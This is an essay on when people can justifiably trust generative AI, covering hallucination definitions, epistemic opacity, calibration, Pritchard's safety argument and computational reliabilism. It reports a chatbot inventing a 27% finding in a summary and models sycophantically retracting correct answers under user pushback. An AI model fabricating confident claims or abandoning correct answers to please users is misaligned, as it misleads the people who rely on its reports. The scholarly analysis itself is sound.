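# Trust in generative AI when answers may be hallucinated and reasoning is hidden

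## What trust, hallucination and opacity mean here

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other material on request. The ones that answer questions, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. People use them for research, medical questions, legal work and programming. Their answers are often right, but the false ones are written as fluently as the true ones. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked when a person should trust such a system, but they sometimes use the same terms to mean different things.

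Sam Illingworth (2026) describes a typical case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 he asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a paper about poetry and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper with Kirsten Jack in 2018, and it contains no such figure. It is a qualitative study of poems that people wrote in workshops at two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and it did not look at memory. The summary also got the year wrong. "I caught this only because the paper is mine," he writes. The summary had the tone of an abstract, and an exact percentage makes a claim look as if somebody has checked it.

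Any other reader would not have known whether the 27% was right, or how often Claude is right when it summarises research. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. Most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the original texts did, but the Claude models stayed close to them. A reader who knew that result would have had some reason to prefer a summary by Claude, but still no way to tell that the 27% was wrong. Illingworth knew that this answer was wrong, but he could infer very little from one wrong answer about how often Claude makes mistakes.

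### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person relies on a system when she acts on its output or forms a belief from it, whatever her attitude to the system. Trust is a willingness to rely on a source without checking it. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with autopilots and other automatic machinery, that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for instance because she has no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a source without trusting it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The audits give the client good reason to rely on the adviser, even though she has no reason to trust him.

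Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a source that make it appropriate to trust, and people can misjudge it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. Prejudice can also lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

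Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Candidates include goodwill, self-interest and moral integrity. Much of this debate goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". If an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner is only disappointed, but a friend who promised to wake him and didn't bother has at least let him down. Later writers usually shorten Baier's remark to betrayal alone. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this leaves out being let down, which is more than disappointment but less than betrayal.

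If trust requires a party that can betray, and a language model cannot, then nobody can properly trust one, whatever its error rate. That may well be correct as an account of the word, but a chatbot user still has to decide whether to act on an answer without checking it. The thinner sense of trust applies to that decision. Durán and Pozzi's survey includes a philosophical account of this kind, on which trusting an AI system amounts to relying on it without monitoring it.

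Even in the thin sense, trust is in tension with checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more people monitor someone, perhaps beyond some threshold, the less they trust that person. Illingworth now asks for the original source of every number he intends to repeat, and opens it. He still relies on the tool to find things, but he no longer trusts it for numbers.

### Hallucination

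Researchers roughly agree that a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it broadly as "plausible yet nonfactual content", which covers almost any fluent error. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the word only for confident errors, where wrong information is given without suitable qualification. If Claude had written that the paper might report a memory effect of about 27%, but that it was unsure, this would still be a hallucination under a definition that counts every factual error. Yona and colleagues would call it a hypothesis, which readers would know not to take as fact.

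There is a good argument for the narrower usage. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models are fluent whatever they write, so plausibility no longer distinguishes one kind of error from another. But an error without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check. The paper counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When they surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

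Hallucination rates from two studies may not be comparable, because the studies may define hallucination differently. If only confident errors count, a developer can lower the rate by training a model to hedge, without making it answer more questions correctly. If every error counts, hedging doesn't affect the rate, which falls only if the model gives more correct answers or declines to answer (abstains) more often. A model that declined every question would score zero under either definition but would be useless.

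*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) attributes the confusion to the many definitions in use, each of which captures a different part of the problem. It adds that any definition has to specify what counts as true for the task and how much of that truth the model had access to. This matters for summaries, because a summary that repeats a mistake in an article is faithful to the article but wrong about the world. The 27% was unfaithful to the article, which is what language generation researchers originally meant by hallucination.

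### Opacity

Illingworth could not have caught the error by watching how Claude arrived at it. The standard term for this, epistemic opacity, comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that bear on whether the result is justified. A process may therefore be opaque to a patient and much less so to an engineer, or opaque to the engineer at first and clear to her later. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a certain kind of knower if the nature of that knower makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and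 are too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate the definition in a way that is useful for AI. They take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, and they replace "know" with two requirements, access to the steps and the ability to survey them. A person may lack access because the machine discards its steps as quickly as it generates them, or may have access to every step but be unable to survey them because there are more than any human has time to check.

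A large language model computes each piece of its answer from billions of numerical weights. Some developers publish the weights, but there are still too many for anyone to check one by one. Durán and Pozzi likewise say that no person or group can stop a deep neural network partway through a run and claim full knowledge of its state.

Undisclosed training data is a different case, because the developer knows, or could find out, which texts went into the model but does not disclose them. Users then cannot tell whether the data covered their subject thoroughly, thinly or through poor sources, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the system is on that subject. By Humphreys's definition, the process is opaque to them but not essentially opaque, because human limits have little to do with why they lack this information.

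Opacity can also come from hidden reasoning. Many current models write intermediate text, a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The provider may show users the whole trace, a summary of it or nothing. Hiding it removes access to steps in ordinary language, many of which a person could have read. A summary gives some of that back, but puts another text between the user and the trace, with its own chances of error. (Whether even a complete trace reflects what produced the answer is a further question.)

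Disclosure would therefore address secrecy about data and reasoning but would not reduce the complexity, and it would help some users more than others. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that the literature also attributes opacity to a person's lack of technical skill, which disclosure would not fix.

An opaque answer can still be correct. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and that physicists kept using simulations whose workings they could not inspect in practice. But opacity prevents users from telling a good answer from a bad one by following the steps. They need some other signal, and the obvious candidate is the system's own stated confidence. But Schliesser quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "AI tools do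 not rate their own confidence accurately".

### Calibration and discrimination

Accuracy in a confidence rating can mean two things. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Among all the answers to which a perfectly calibrated system gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise for every other level:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

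Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, case by case. A system discriminates well if its right answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues show with a simple example that a system can be perfectly calibrated without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The user can expect about 40 of every 100 answers to be wrong, but cannot use the confidence figure to tell which, because it is the same for all of them. If the system gave the same answers but reported 100% confidence in the right ones and 0% in the wrong ones, it would still be perfectly calibrated and no more accurate, but the user could discard every error.

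A reader of Illingworth's summary would not have known how often the system is right or whether this answer is right. Calibration helps with the first, and discrimination with the second. But the 60% holds for the mix of questions on which it was measured, and the rate may be quite different for other kinds of question.

Calibrated trust is a user's trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short of that. A person can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model, for example by learning from experience to ignore its stated confidence.

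"Epistemic uncertainty" also has two meanings. It can mean that the user doesn't know whether an answer is right or how reliable its source is. In machine learning it means the model's lack of knowledge, which, as Kim and colleagues explain, researchers try to estimate as a signal of wrong answers. A method that probed Claude's internal state might have detected considerable uncertainty behind the 27%, although the sentence on Illingworth's screen expressed none. Conversely, a user may be very unsure about an answer that the model would repeat every time. Measuring the model's uncertainty helps the user only if she sees the result in a form she interprets correctly.

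### Four views and four questions

Researchers have put forward four views of when trust in generative AI is justified. Pritchard holds that generative AI does not deserve trust even if it is usually right, because it could too easily have been wrong. Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may justifiably believe an opaque system's results if the process behind them is reliable. Lee and See hold that trust should match what the system can do, so that people rely on it only where it performs well. A more demanding view requires disclosure, a way to challenge answers, and outside oversight. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) give a version of this view in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, where they hold that a system must communicate its limits, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and respect what users themselves know.

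Part of the disagreement is about what trust is, which evidence will not settle. The rest depends on four questions that researchers can investigate.

- Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong? If it can, its warnings could guide trust one answer at a time, and a good average would matter less.
- Do people read confidence and fluency correctly? Matching trust to reliability depends on users who notice the right signals and give them the right weight.
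- Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer? The case for disclosure is much weaker if readers of a trace do no better than people who see only the conclusion.
- Can checking take the place of trust? Where checking is cheap and dependable, a user can rely on a system without having to decide whether it deserves trust.

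## The view that generative AI does not deserve trust

Pritchard accepts that generative AI usually gives accurate answers. In the August 2026 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, he argues that people still should not trust it as a source of information, and that someone whose only reason for believing a claim is that an AI system produced it does not have knowledge. One of his two arguments concerns the kind of trust people have in each other and depends on whether an AI system believes what it presents. The other also covers trust in objects, such as parachutes and cars, and depends on how easily the answers could have been wrong.

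### An informant without beliefs

The argument from belief has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A trustworthy informant presents information that it believes to be true.
2. Nothing can believe a piece of information without understanding it.
3. Generative AI does not understand the information in its answers.
4. So generative AI cannot be trustworthy in the way that a person can.

Lying is the obvious case that supports the first premise. If you find out that an informant lied to you, you will feel betrayed even if what they said happened to be true. Pritchard adds a less obvious case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because that is her job, but she believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Whether she is lying depends on one's theory of lying, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would probably still feel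 betrayed on finding out what she believes.

He supports the third premise by pointing to how these systems work. Training on huge amounts of human material makes a model very good at mimicking human thought, but mimicking reasoning does not necessarily involve reasoning. In his example, a system may describe one picture correctly and get a second one completely wrong because a few pixels differ, although the two look identical to a person. He concludes that the system does not see what is in the picture. On this account, generative AI is more like a thermometer, which cannot believe or disbelieve its own readings, than a liar. People who trust it as they would trust a person are showing the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

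The pixel example is weaker than it looks, because the study he cites for it dates from 2019, before today's chatbots, and because strange errors do not prove a lack of understanding. People can see even though they fall for optical illusions that would not affect a light meter. Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model could have beliefs. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI and testimony, Bell (2026) presumes that current systems have no mental states, but notes that functionalist theories, which define a mental state by the role it plays, seem to leave room for them.

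Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does little to help someone decide whether to act on an answer. Pritchard himself thinks that the creationist teacher's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches. Her lack of belief in evolution explains why they would feel betrayed, but it gives them no reason to doubt the theory.

### Can a machine testify?

Lackey devised the example of the creationist teacher to show that pupils can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. The example concerns testimony, which in philosophy means telling people things, in court or elsewhere. Most accounts of testimony allow only persons to give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this restriction to three assumptions: a testifier must intend to tell, must be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the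 kind of thing that can be trusted.

The strongest case for machine testimony removes the requirements on a testifier one at a time. A testifier need not intend to tell anyone anything, since readers learn about Sylvia Plath from diaries published after her death. Nor must a testifier believe what she says, since pupils can learn about evolution from a creationist teacher. Responsibility can lie with the people and institutions behind a system, much as someone who trusts a bridge is trusting its engineers. The remaining requirement is that a hearer reasonably takes the words as conveying information, which is one of two alternative conditions in Lackey's definition of testimony. A chatbot's answer seems to meet it.

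Lackey nevertheless reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Her position has some support, because each example lacks either belief or the intention to inform, but not both. Plath presumably believed much of what she wrote, and the creationist intends to inform her pupils. A chatbot is usually thought to have neither belief nor intention, and the examples do not show that testimony is possible without both.

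An automated station announcement is a closer parallel to a chatbot. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls such an announcement "fake testimony", but she concedes that a traveller who discovers that no live person is speaking still has just as much reason to believe it. That reason presumably comes from the railway's procedures, and a comparable reason to believe a chatbot would also need a source.

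Freiman agrees that AI systems have no intentions and proposes a new category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state or imply a proposition. An AI system must have generated it, with no other person directly involved. The hearer must experience it much as she would a person's testimony. A virtual assistant's report of how many vaccine doses have been given, based on World Health Organization data, would qualify. A text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud would not, because he composed it.

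The hearer gains knowledge by Freiman's definition if the proposition is also true. This definition is too generous because it does not require the system to be reliable. Under it, a chatbot that invented ten statistics, one of which happened to be correct, would give its user knowledge of that one. The third condition does not solve this problem, because sounding human does not make an answer more likely to be true and may lead people to trust it when they should not.

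Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set stricter conditions for the related act of asserting. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that a model trained only to predict text does not meet the first condition. A model also fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but still cannot assert because nobody can sanction it. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), one way of transmitting knowledge depends on being a cooperative speaker, but systems without this ability may still transmit knowledge in some other way.

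Bell doubts that new categories help much. Agreeing to call AI output "AI-testimony" does not help a user decide which of two AI systems to believe. To answer such questions, he suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. For example, there is already a literature on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree. Löschke, in *Credible LLMs*, also sets trustworthiness aside and proposes assessing language models by their credibility.

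Even if a machine can testify, a user would still need some reason to think that its testimony is good, since liars and gossips testify too. Pritchard's second argument is that the user has no such reason.

### Reliable but unsafe

The argument from safety does not mention beliefs or understanding.

1. It is appropriate to trust a source only if the source is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.
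2. Generative AI could easily have been wrong, even where it is right.
3. So it is not appropriate to trust generative AI.

Pritchard also holds that knowledge requires safety. A belief that rests only on an AI system's output is therefore not knowledge, even if it is true.

He explains the first premise with a parachute that opens 99% of the time, which makes it statistically reliable. But suppose a design flaw makes it almost fail every time someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust this parachute, however often it opens, because so little would have to change for it to fail. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) makes the general point that an improbable event may be close, because a small disturbance would bring it about, while a more probable one may be remote.

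The parachute is not a very good test of this, because a 1% chance of death is intolerable whether or not each opening is a close call. He also argues that parachutists carry a reserve because it makes failure remote, and not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve improves the statistics too. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, and the failures are independent, both fail together in

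0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of jumps, or one in 10,000. To separate the two ideas, we could imagine a flawed parachute that almost fails every time but actually fails once in ten million jumps, and a sturdy design of which one in 100 is defective. I suspect most people would jump with the flawed one.

His lottery example is better. If you hold a ticket in a national lottery and conclude after the draw that it has lost, simply because the odds against it were so long, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know that it has lost. You would have reasoned the same way if it had won. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, even though your risk of error may be higher. For example, if one ticket in 50 million wins and a newspaper misprints the result once in a million editions, the newspaper's reader is more likely to be wrong than someone who only considers the odds. Knowledge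 therefore seems to need something besides a high probability of being right.

It is less clear that safety is needed for action than for knowledge. Pritchard asks how you would feel if somebody tore up your lottery ticket because it had probably lost. You would be appalled, but safety isn't needed to explain that reaction, since an unchecked ticket is still worth something and tearing it up gains nothing. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may reasonably go by how often it is right and how bad a mistake would be. The argument for requiring safety is stronger when she wants to know the answer or intends to pass it on as fact.

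His conclusion covers only the user whose sole basis for believing something is that it came from generative AI. He does not conclude that people should stop using the technology, or that they cannot gain knowledge with its help. A user who watches for hallucinations and has independent support for the answer may have a safe basis for belief even though the system is not safe. He also leaves open the possibility that developers could make a future system safe. He doubts that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, will be different, because developers usually describe it as an extension of generative AI.

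### Epistemic indifference

The second premise rests on a difference between hallucinations and human experts' mistakes. Pritchard says that an expert who gets something wrong is either confused, in which case she was at least trying to be accurate, or deceiving her audience, in which case she believes that what she says is false. He thinks that hallucinations are neither, and uses Johan Fredrikzon's term for them, "epistemic indifference". On this view, a model can be generally reliable and still unsafe. It is accurate by default because it has learned to imitate expert answers, but it has no concern for whether an answer is true, so it also easily produces false ones, sometimes in surprising places.

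His evidence is that when a user objects, the model usually withdraws the false statement at once and agrees that it was false. He reasons that a confused informant would not give in so readily and a deceiver would double down, so he concludes that the model is an informant indifferent to the truth.

But models also withdraw correct answers when a user insists that they are wrong. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which Bell lists among the features that affect whether people are justified in relying on AI output. If a model gives in whether it was right or wrong, its retraction is little evidence about the original answer. It may only reflect training that rewards agreeableness. A junior doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis when a consultant frowns is too deferential, but we would not conclude that she never cared what was wrong with the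 patient.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologize because they echo the kinds of things humans say. A retraction may be an echo too, and this possibility weakens the inference further. If a model has no beliefs, as claimed in the first argument, it cannot sincerely concede an error, so its concession is poor evidence of how the error arose. Comparing how often a model abandons true and false answers under the same pressure would be more informative. A model that kept the true ones much more often would show some sensitivity to truth.

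Sycophancy also seems to count against trusting a model, since an informant who changes her answer to please you is not tracking the truth. It gives users a good reason to discount what a model says after they have pushed back, but it does not show that the model produced its first answer without regard to the truth.

A related claim is that chatbots produce "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech made without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They reasoned that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that they are to produce convincing, human-like text. Either way, they argued, its output is at least "soft"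 bullshit, which involves indifference to truth but no plan to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. They suggested more tentatively that it may be "hard" bullshit, which does involve such a plan, because the system imitates a speaker with something to say. They also rejected the word "hallucination" because it implies that the system normally perceives the world and has for once misperceived it, when the same process produces both its true and its false answers.

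Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the thesis has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent. He thinks this failure helps show what language models are for, and he distinguishes several philosophical accounts of what it means for an artefact to have a function. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it conflicts with current ideas of good teaching.

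The thesis is most open to objection on the question of function. Predicting the next word of a text does not require the text to be true. But developers then train models in other ways, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world. An error by such a model would be a failure at its task, which is how we usually think of human mistakes.

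Pritchard's own comparison with a thermometer shows a more basic problem with the appeal to indifference. A thermometer does not care about the temperature, but people can still trust a good one because its reading depends reliably on the temperature. So indifference to truth does not make a source unsafe. The second premise also needs the claim that a model's answers depend only weakly on the facts, which may be true of some answers but not others.

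### Errors that cluster

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets all 900 questions about well-documented facts right, but it gets half of the 100 questions that ask for obscure citations wrong. If we treat the model as one source, it is 95% reliable but unsafe, meaning that it could easily be wrong. If we treat it as two sources, one for each kind of question, the first may be both reliable and safe while the second is neither, in which case no source is reliable but unsafe.

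Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that fluent errors will appear where a task requires fresh access to the facts. The prediction rests on how facts influence an output. A report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead may come from a calibrated instrument, with logs and later checks that would expose a mistake. A text-only model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in these reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading depends on the sample. Reynolds also predicts that remedies will help selectively. Looking up documents, for instance, should help where the model lacked a record but do less for other tasks. Experiments would need to test these predictions.

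This changes how the lottery example applies. The newspaper is a better basis than the odds because its report depends on the draw. A model's answer about a well-documented event likewise depends on the event, through the many texts that describe it. Illingworth's 27% depended on nothing in his article. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, by the philosopher Judith Simon on the Blog of the APA, goes further than Pritchard and counts every correct response as epistemic luck, because the system generates text by probability. That does not follow, since a six from a die loaded to land on six nearly every time is hardly luck, even though the die is probabilistic.

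Pritchard could answer that the errors turn up in surprising places, so users cannot tell in advance which kind of question they are asking. If so, they can divide the questions into two groups only in hindsight. A division made in hindsight can be rigged, since any correct answer belongs to some category narrow enough to contain no errors. The division helps a user only if she can recognise the category before she sees the answer. Whether she can is an empirical question, and Pritchard offers no measurements that would settle it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that reliability claims should specify the users and the conditions of use. By that standard, neither the "general reliability" he grants to AI nor general unsafety is yet a definite claim.

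There is also no agreed way to measure how close an error was. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that Timothy Williamson, one of the main defenders of safety, relies on close possibilities without formally defining closeness. Researchers could slightly reword a question to a language model, or ask it again, and calculate the percentage of wrong answers, but safety measured this way is just reliability over a set of similar cases.

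If safety requires more than a low chance of error, the standard may be impossible to meet. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. Whenever a wrong word has any chance of being chosen, a different draw would have produced it, just as different lottery balls would have made a losing ticket win. A model that erred once in a billion attempts would then still be unsafe. Pritchard does not make this argument, and to avoid its conclusion he would need some way to treat such errors as remote possibilities.

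### Human experts and accountability

Human experts would also fail the safety test in some situations. A doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis at the end of a long shift may be right but could easily have been wrong. Her effort to be accurate affects whether we blame her, but safety depends on how easily she could have made an error, and good intentions reduce that risk only partly. On a strict reading of the test, her patients would not gain knowledge from her word alone. This result is not absurd, and it may be why people ask for second opinions. The test therefore separates safe situations from unsafe ones, and both kinds occur with people and with machines.

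People also rely on others to catch their mistakes. Pritchard regards a respected newspaper as safe because it takes great care to print the right lottery numbers. An individual reporter might be careless, but readers are also relying on the editors and their procedures. An AI system with built-in checks can be safer in the same way. Reynolds describes a model that writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and revises. The model may be unsafe on its own but much less so with these checks.

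Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks such checks do not remove one difference. Her argument begins with how scientists depend on each other. Modern research teams divide up the work, and often no member can vouch for all of it. A scientist may lack the expertise even to check a colleague's work. Most philosophers who write about this conclude that science needs the kind of trust that somebody can betray. Scientists trust colleagues to follow accepted procedures and to report honestly what they did. Peer review, training and good records limit this trust, but they also depend on people doing their part.

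The account extends to instruments. A biologist may use a microscope without understanding its optics, provided that somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Her dependence on the instrument is then dependence on other people. Koskinen argues that this does not hold for AI systems that are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Even their developers cannot follow all the steps, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for how they work, and the systems cannot take responsibility for themselves. Scientists therefore depend on these systems in a way that they previously depended only on people, but there is nobody suitable to trust. She calls such systems "quasi-agents".

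Responsibility matters here partly because research involves value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real case. With an ordinary instrument, a scientist can trust the person who made that judgement, but a trained image classifier may reflect such judgements without anyone having made them.

Thorough testing is the usual response, and computational reliabilism treats it as sufficient. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but says that testing justifies reliance without settling the question of trust. She is also doubtful about how many errors a human supervisor can catch. Researchers have designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A scientist will notice if a seagull is labeled as a toaster, but may well miss an equally serious error that is less obvious.

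Koskinen replies to the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that science does not accept what happens in somebody's head as a justification. Historians do not simply take a witness's memory as evidence, because they know how memory fails. A mathematician has to publish a proof that others can examine, however she arrived at the theorem. When the only support for a result is that an opaque system produced it, there may be no independent justification to examine. Koskinen sees no such problem when scientists use AI to suggest a hypothesis and then test it by other means, which is close to what Pritchard allows.

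This reply seems to me right about science, but the demand for full understanding looks too strong. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they cause unconsciousness. An anaesthetist still takes responsibility for the dose, based on trials and experience, and a patient can hold her to account if it goes wrong. Somebody could answer for an AI system in a similar way, by testing it, stating where it may be used and accepting the blame for failures. Koskinen concludes that scientists' current use of opaque systems does not fit the accepted account of trust in science, and that neither is easy to abandon. She does not claim that scientists must give up these systems in the meantime.

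## The view that a good track record justifies trust

Computational reliabilism accepts the opacity that worries Koskinen but holds that a good track record can still justify trust. People can find out how often a system's results are right, even if nobody can explain how it reached any one of them. The view adapts reliabilism, a general theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979.

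Durán and Formanek proposed the adaptation in 2018, with computer simulations in mind. Slightly simplified, their principle is:

If a person's belief in p results from a reliable computer simulation, then that belief is justified.

Here p is any claim about the simulation's results, for instance that the Arctic will get warmer. A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, so the principle allows for errors. Reliability is a tendency, so one success doesn't establish it. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck is no reason to expect another.

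Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this ignores how much work scientists put into showing that their methods are sound. So they add a second step. A researcher may be justified in believing a result simply because the simulation is reliable, but if she claims that the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of methods ends.

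### Four sources of evidence

Evidence for reliability has to come from outside the computation, because nobody can survey the computation itself. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence and think some are stronger than others, but they offer no way to measure how much each contributes.

Verification and validation provide the strongest grounds for trust. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. Verification comes closest to examining how the system works inside, because engineers may inspect the code. But they check that the code implements the right equations, and do not need to trace the billions of operations in a particular run.

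In robustness analysis, researchers check whether different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both gave similar dates for the epidemic's peak, which suggests that the timing did not depend on the details of either model. Their estimates of how many people would be infected differed by 5–10%, and the researchers traced the gap to the second model's simpler treatment of contacts. Anyone can make this comparison from the outputs and the main assumptions. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a mistake, and these two shared their starting conditions.

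A history of successful and failed use is the third source. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not, so a new simulation may inherit some credibility from the methods used to build it. But a record from one setting may not carry over to another. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996, the rocket broke up because its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store.

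Expert knowledge is often the weakest source, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible. Some fields have to rely more on their judgement. Climate scientists, for instance, have too little data to validate some simulations thoroughly.

### From simulations to machine learning

These sources apply less well to neural networks, which today's chatbots are built on. The developers of a simulation know which equations it should solve. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, points out that nobody has a comparably compact description of the procedure a trained neural network carries out. So there is little to verify the network against, and validation becomes more important.

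Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning by including more kinds of evidence. He sorts what he calls reliability indicators into three groups. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, which covers how well the system incorporates established concepts and theories. The third is social, and includes replication, debate and whether other researchers accept or reject the results. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and the importance of each varies from case to case.

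Durán uses a notorious example to explain why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to label ID photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal", and it labelled about 95% correctly. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's label justified anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. Crime is a social and legal category, and the network used only facial features, with no knowledge about the causes of crime.

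The network's 95% accuracy is not enough to justify trusting it, partly because it was measured on a particular collection of photographs, about 40% of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted. Suppose the network is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only about 16% of those it flags will be criminals. This also assumes that whatever pattern it found in the photographs holds for the public.

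Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The system drew on biomedical papers and a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and led them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. He thinks they had better grounds for believing this result than if a system without that knowledge had picked the same drug from patterns in data. Other researchers then warned that baricitinib could harm patients with weakened immune systems. Durán considers such debate part of what makes the system reliable, because it establishes where the results apply.

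### Containing hallucinations

Generative models are a harder case because they produce long and detailed outputs that can be wrong in many ways. Rathkopf argues that they can still contribute to knowledge, provided that scientists can anticipate the errors that matter. He calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" if it meets two conditions:

- It disrupts reasoning. Somebody who accepts it would draw a different conclusion or make a different decision, and it is not a deliberate simplification like a physicist's frictionless plane.
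- It resists anticipation. There is no known method for identifying the conditions under which such errors are more or less likely.

An error that meets only the first condition may be serious, but scientists can guard against it. Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developers acknowledged that it may invent plausible structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Training on a curated archive of experimentally determined structures reduces the number of errors. The model also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, which it learned to produce by comparing predictions with known structures. High scores have generally agreed with later experiments. Parts with low scores often appear as loose strands, and biologists know not to rely much on their shape.

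GenCast, a weather model from the same company, has a different warning signal, which is how much its forecasts differ from one another. It produces many forecasts from different random starting points. If they agree that a storm will hit the coast, forecasters can be more confident than if the forecasts scatter. In tests, the spread of the forecasts closely matched the size of the actual errors up to two weeks ahead.

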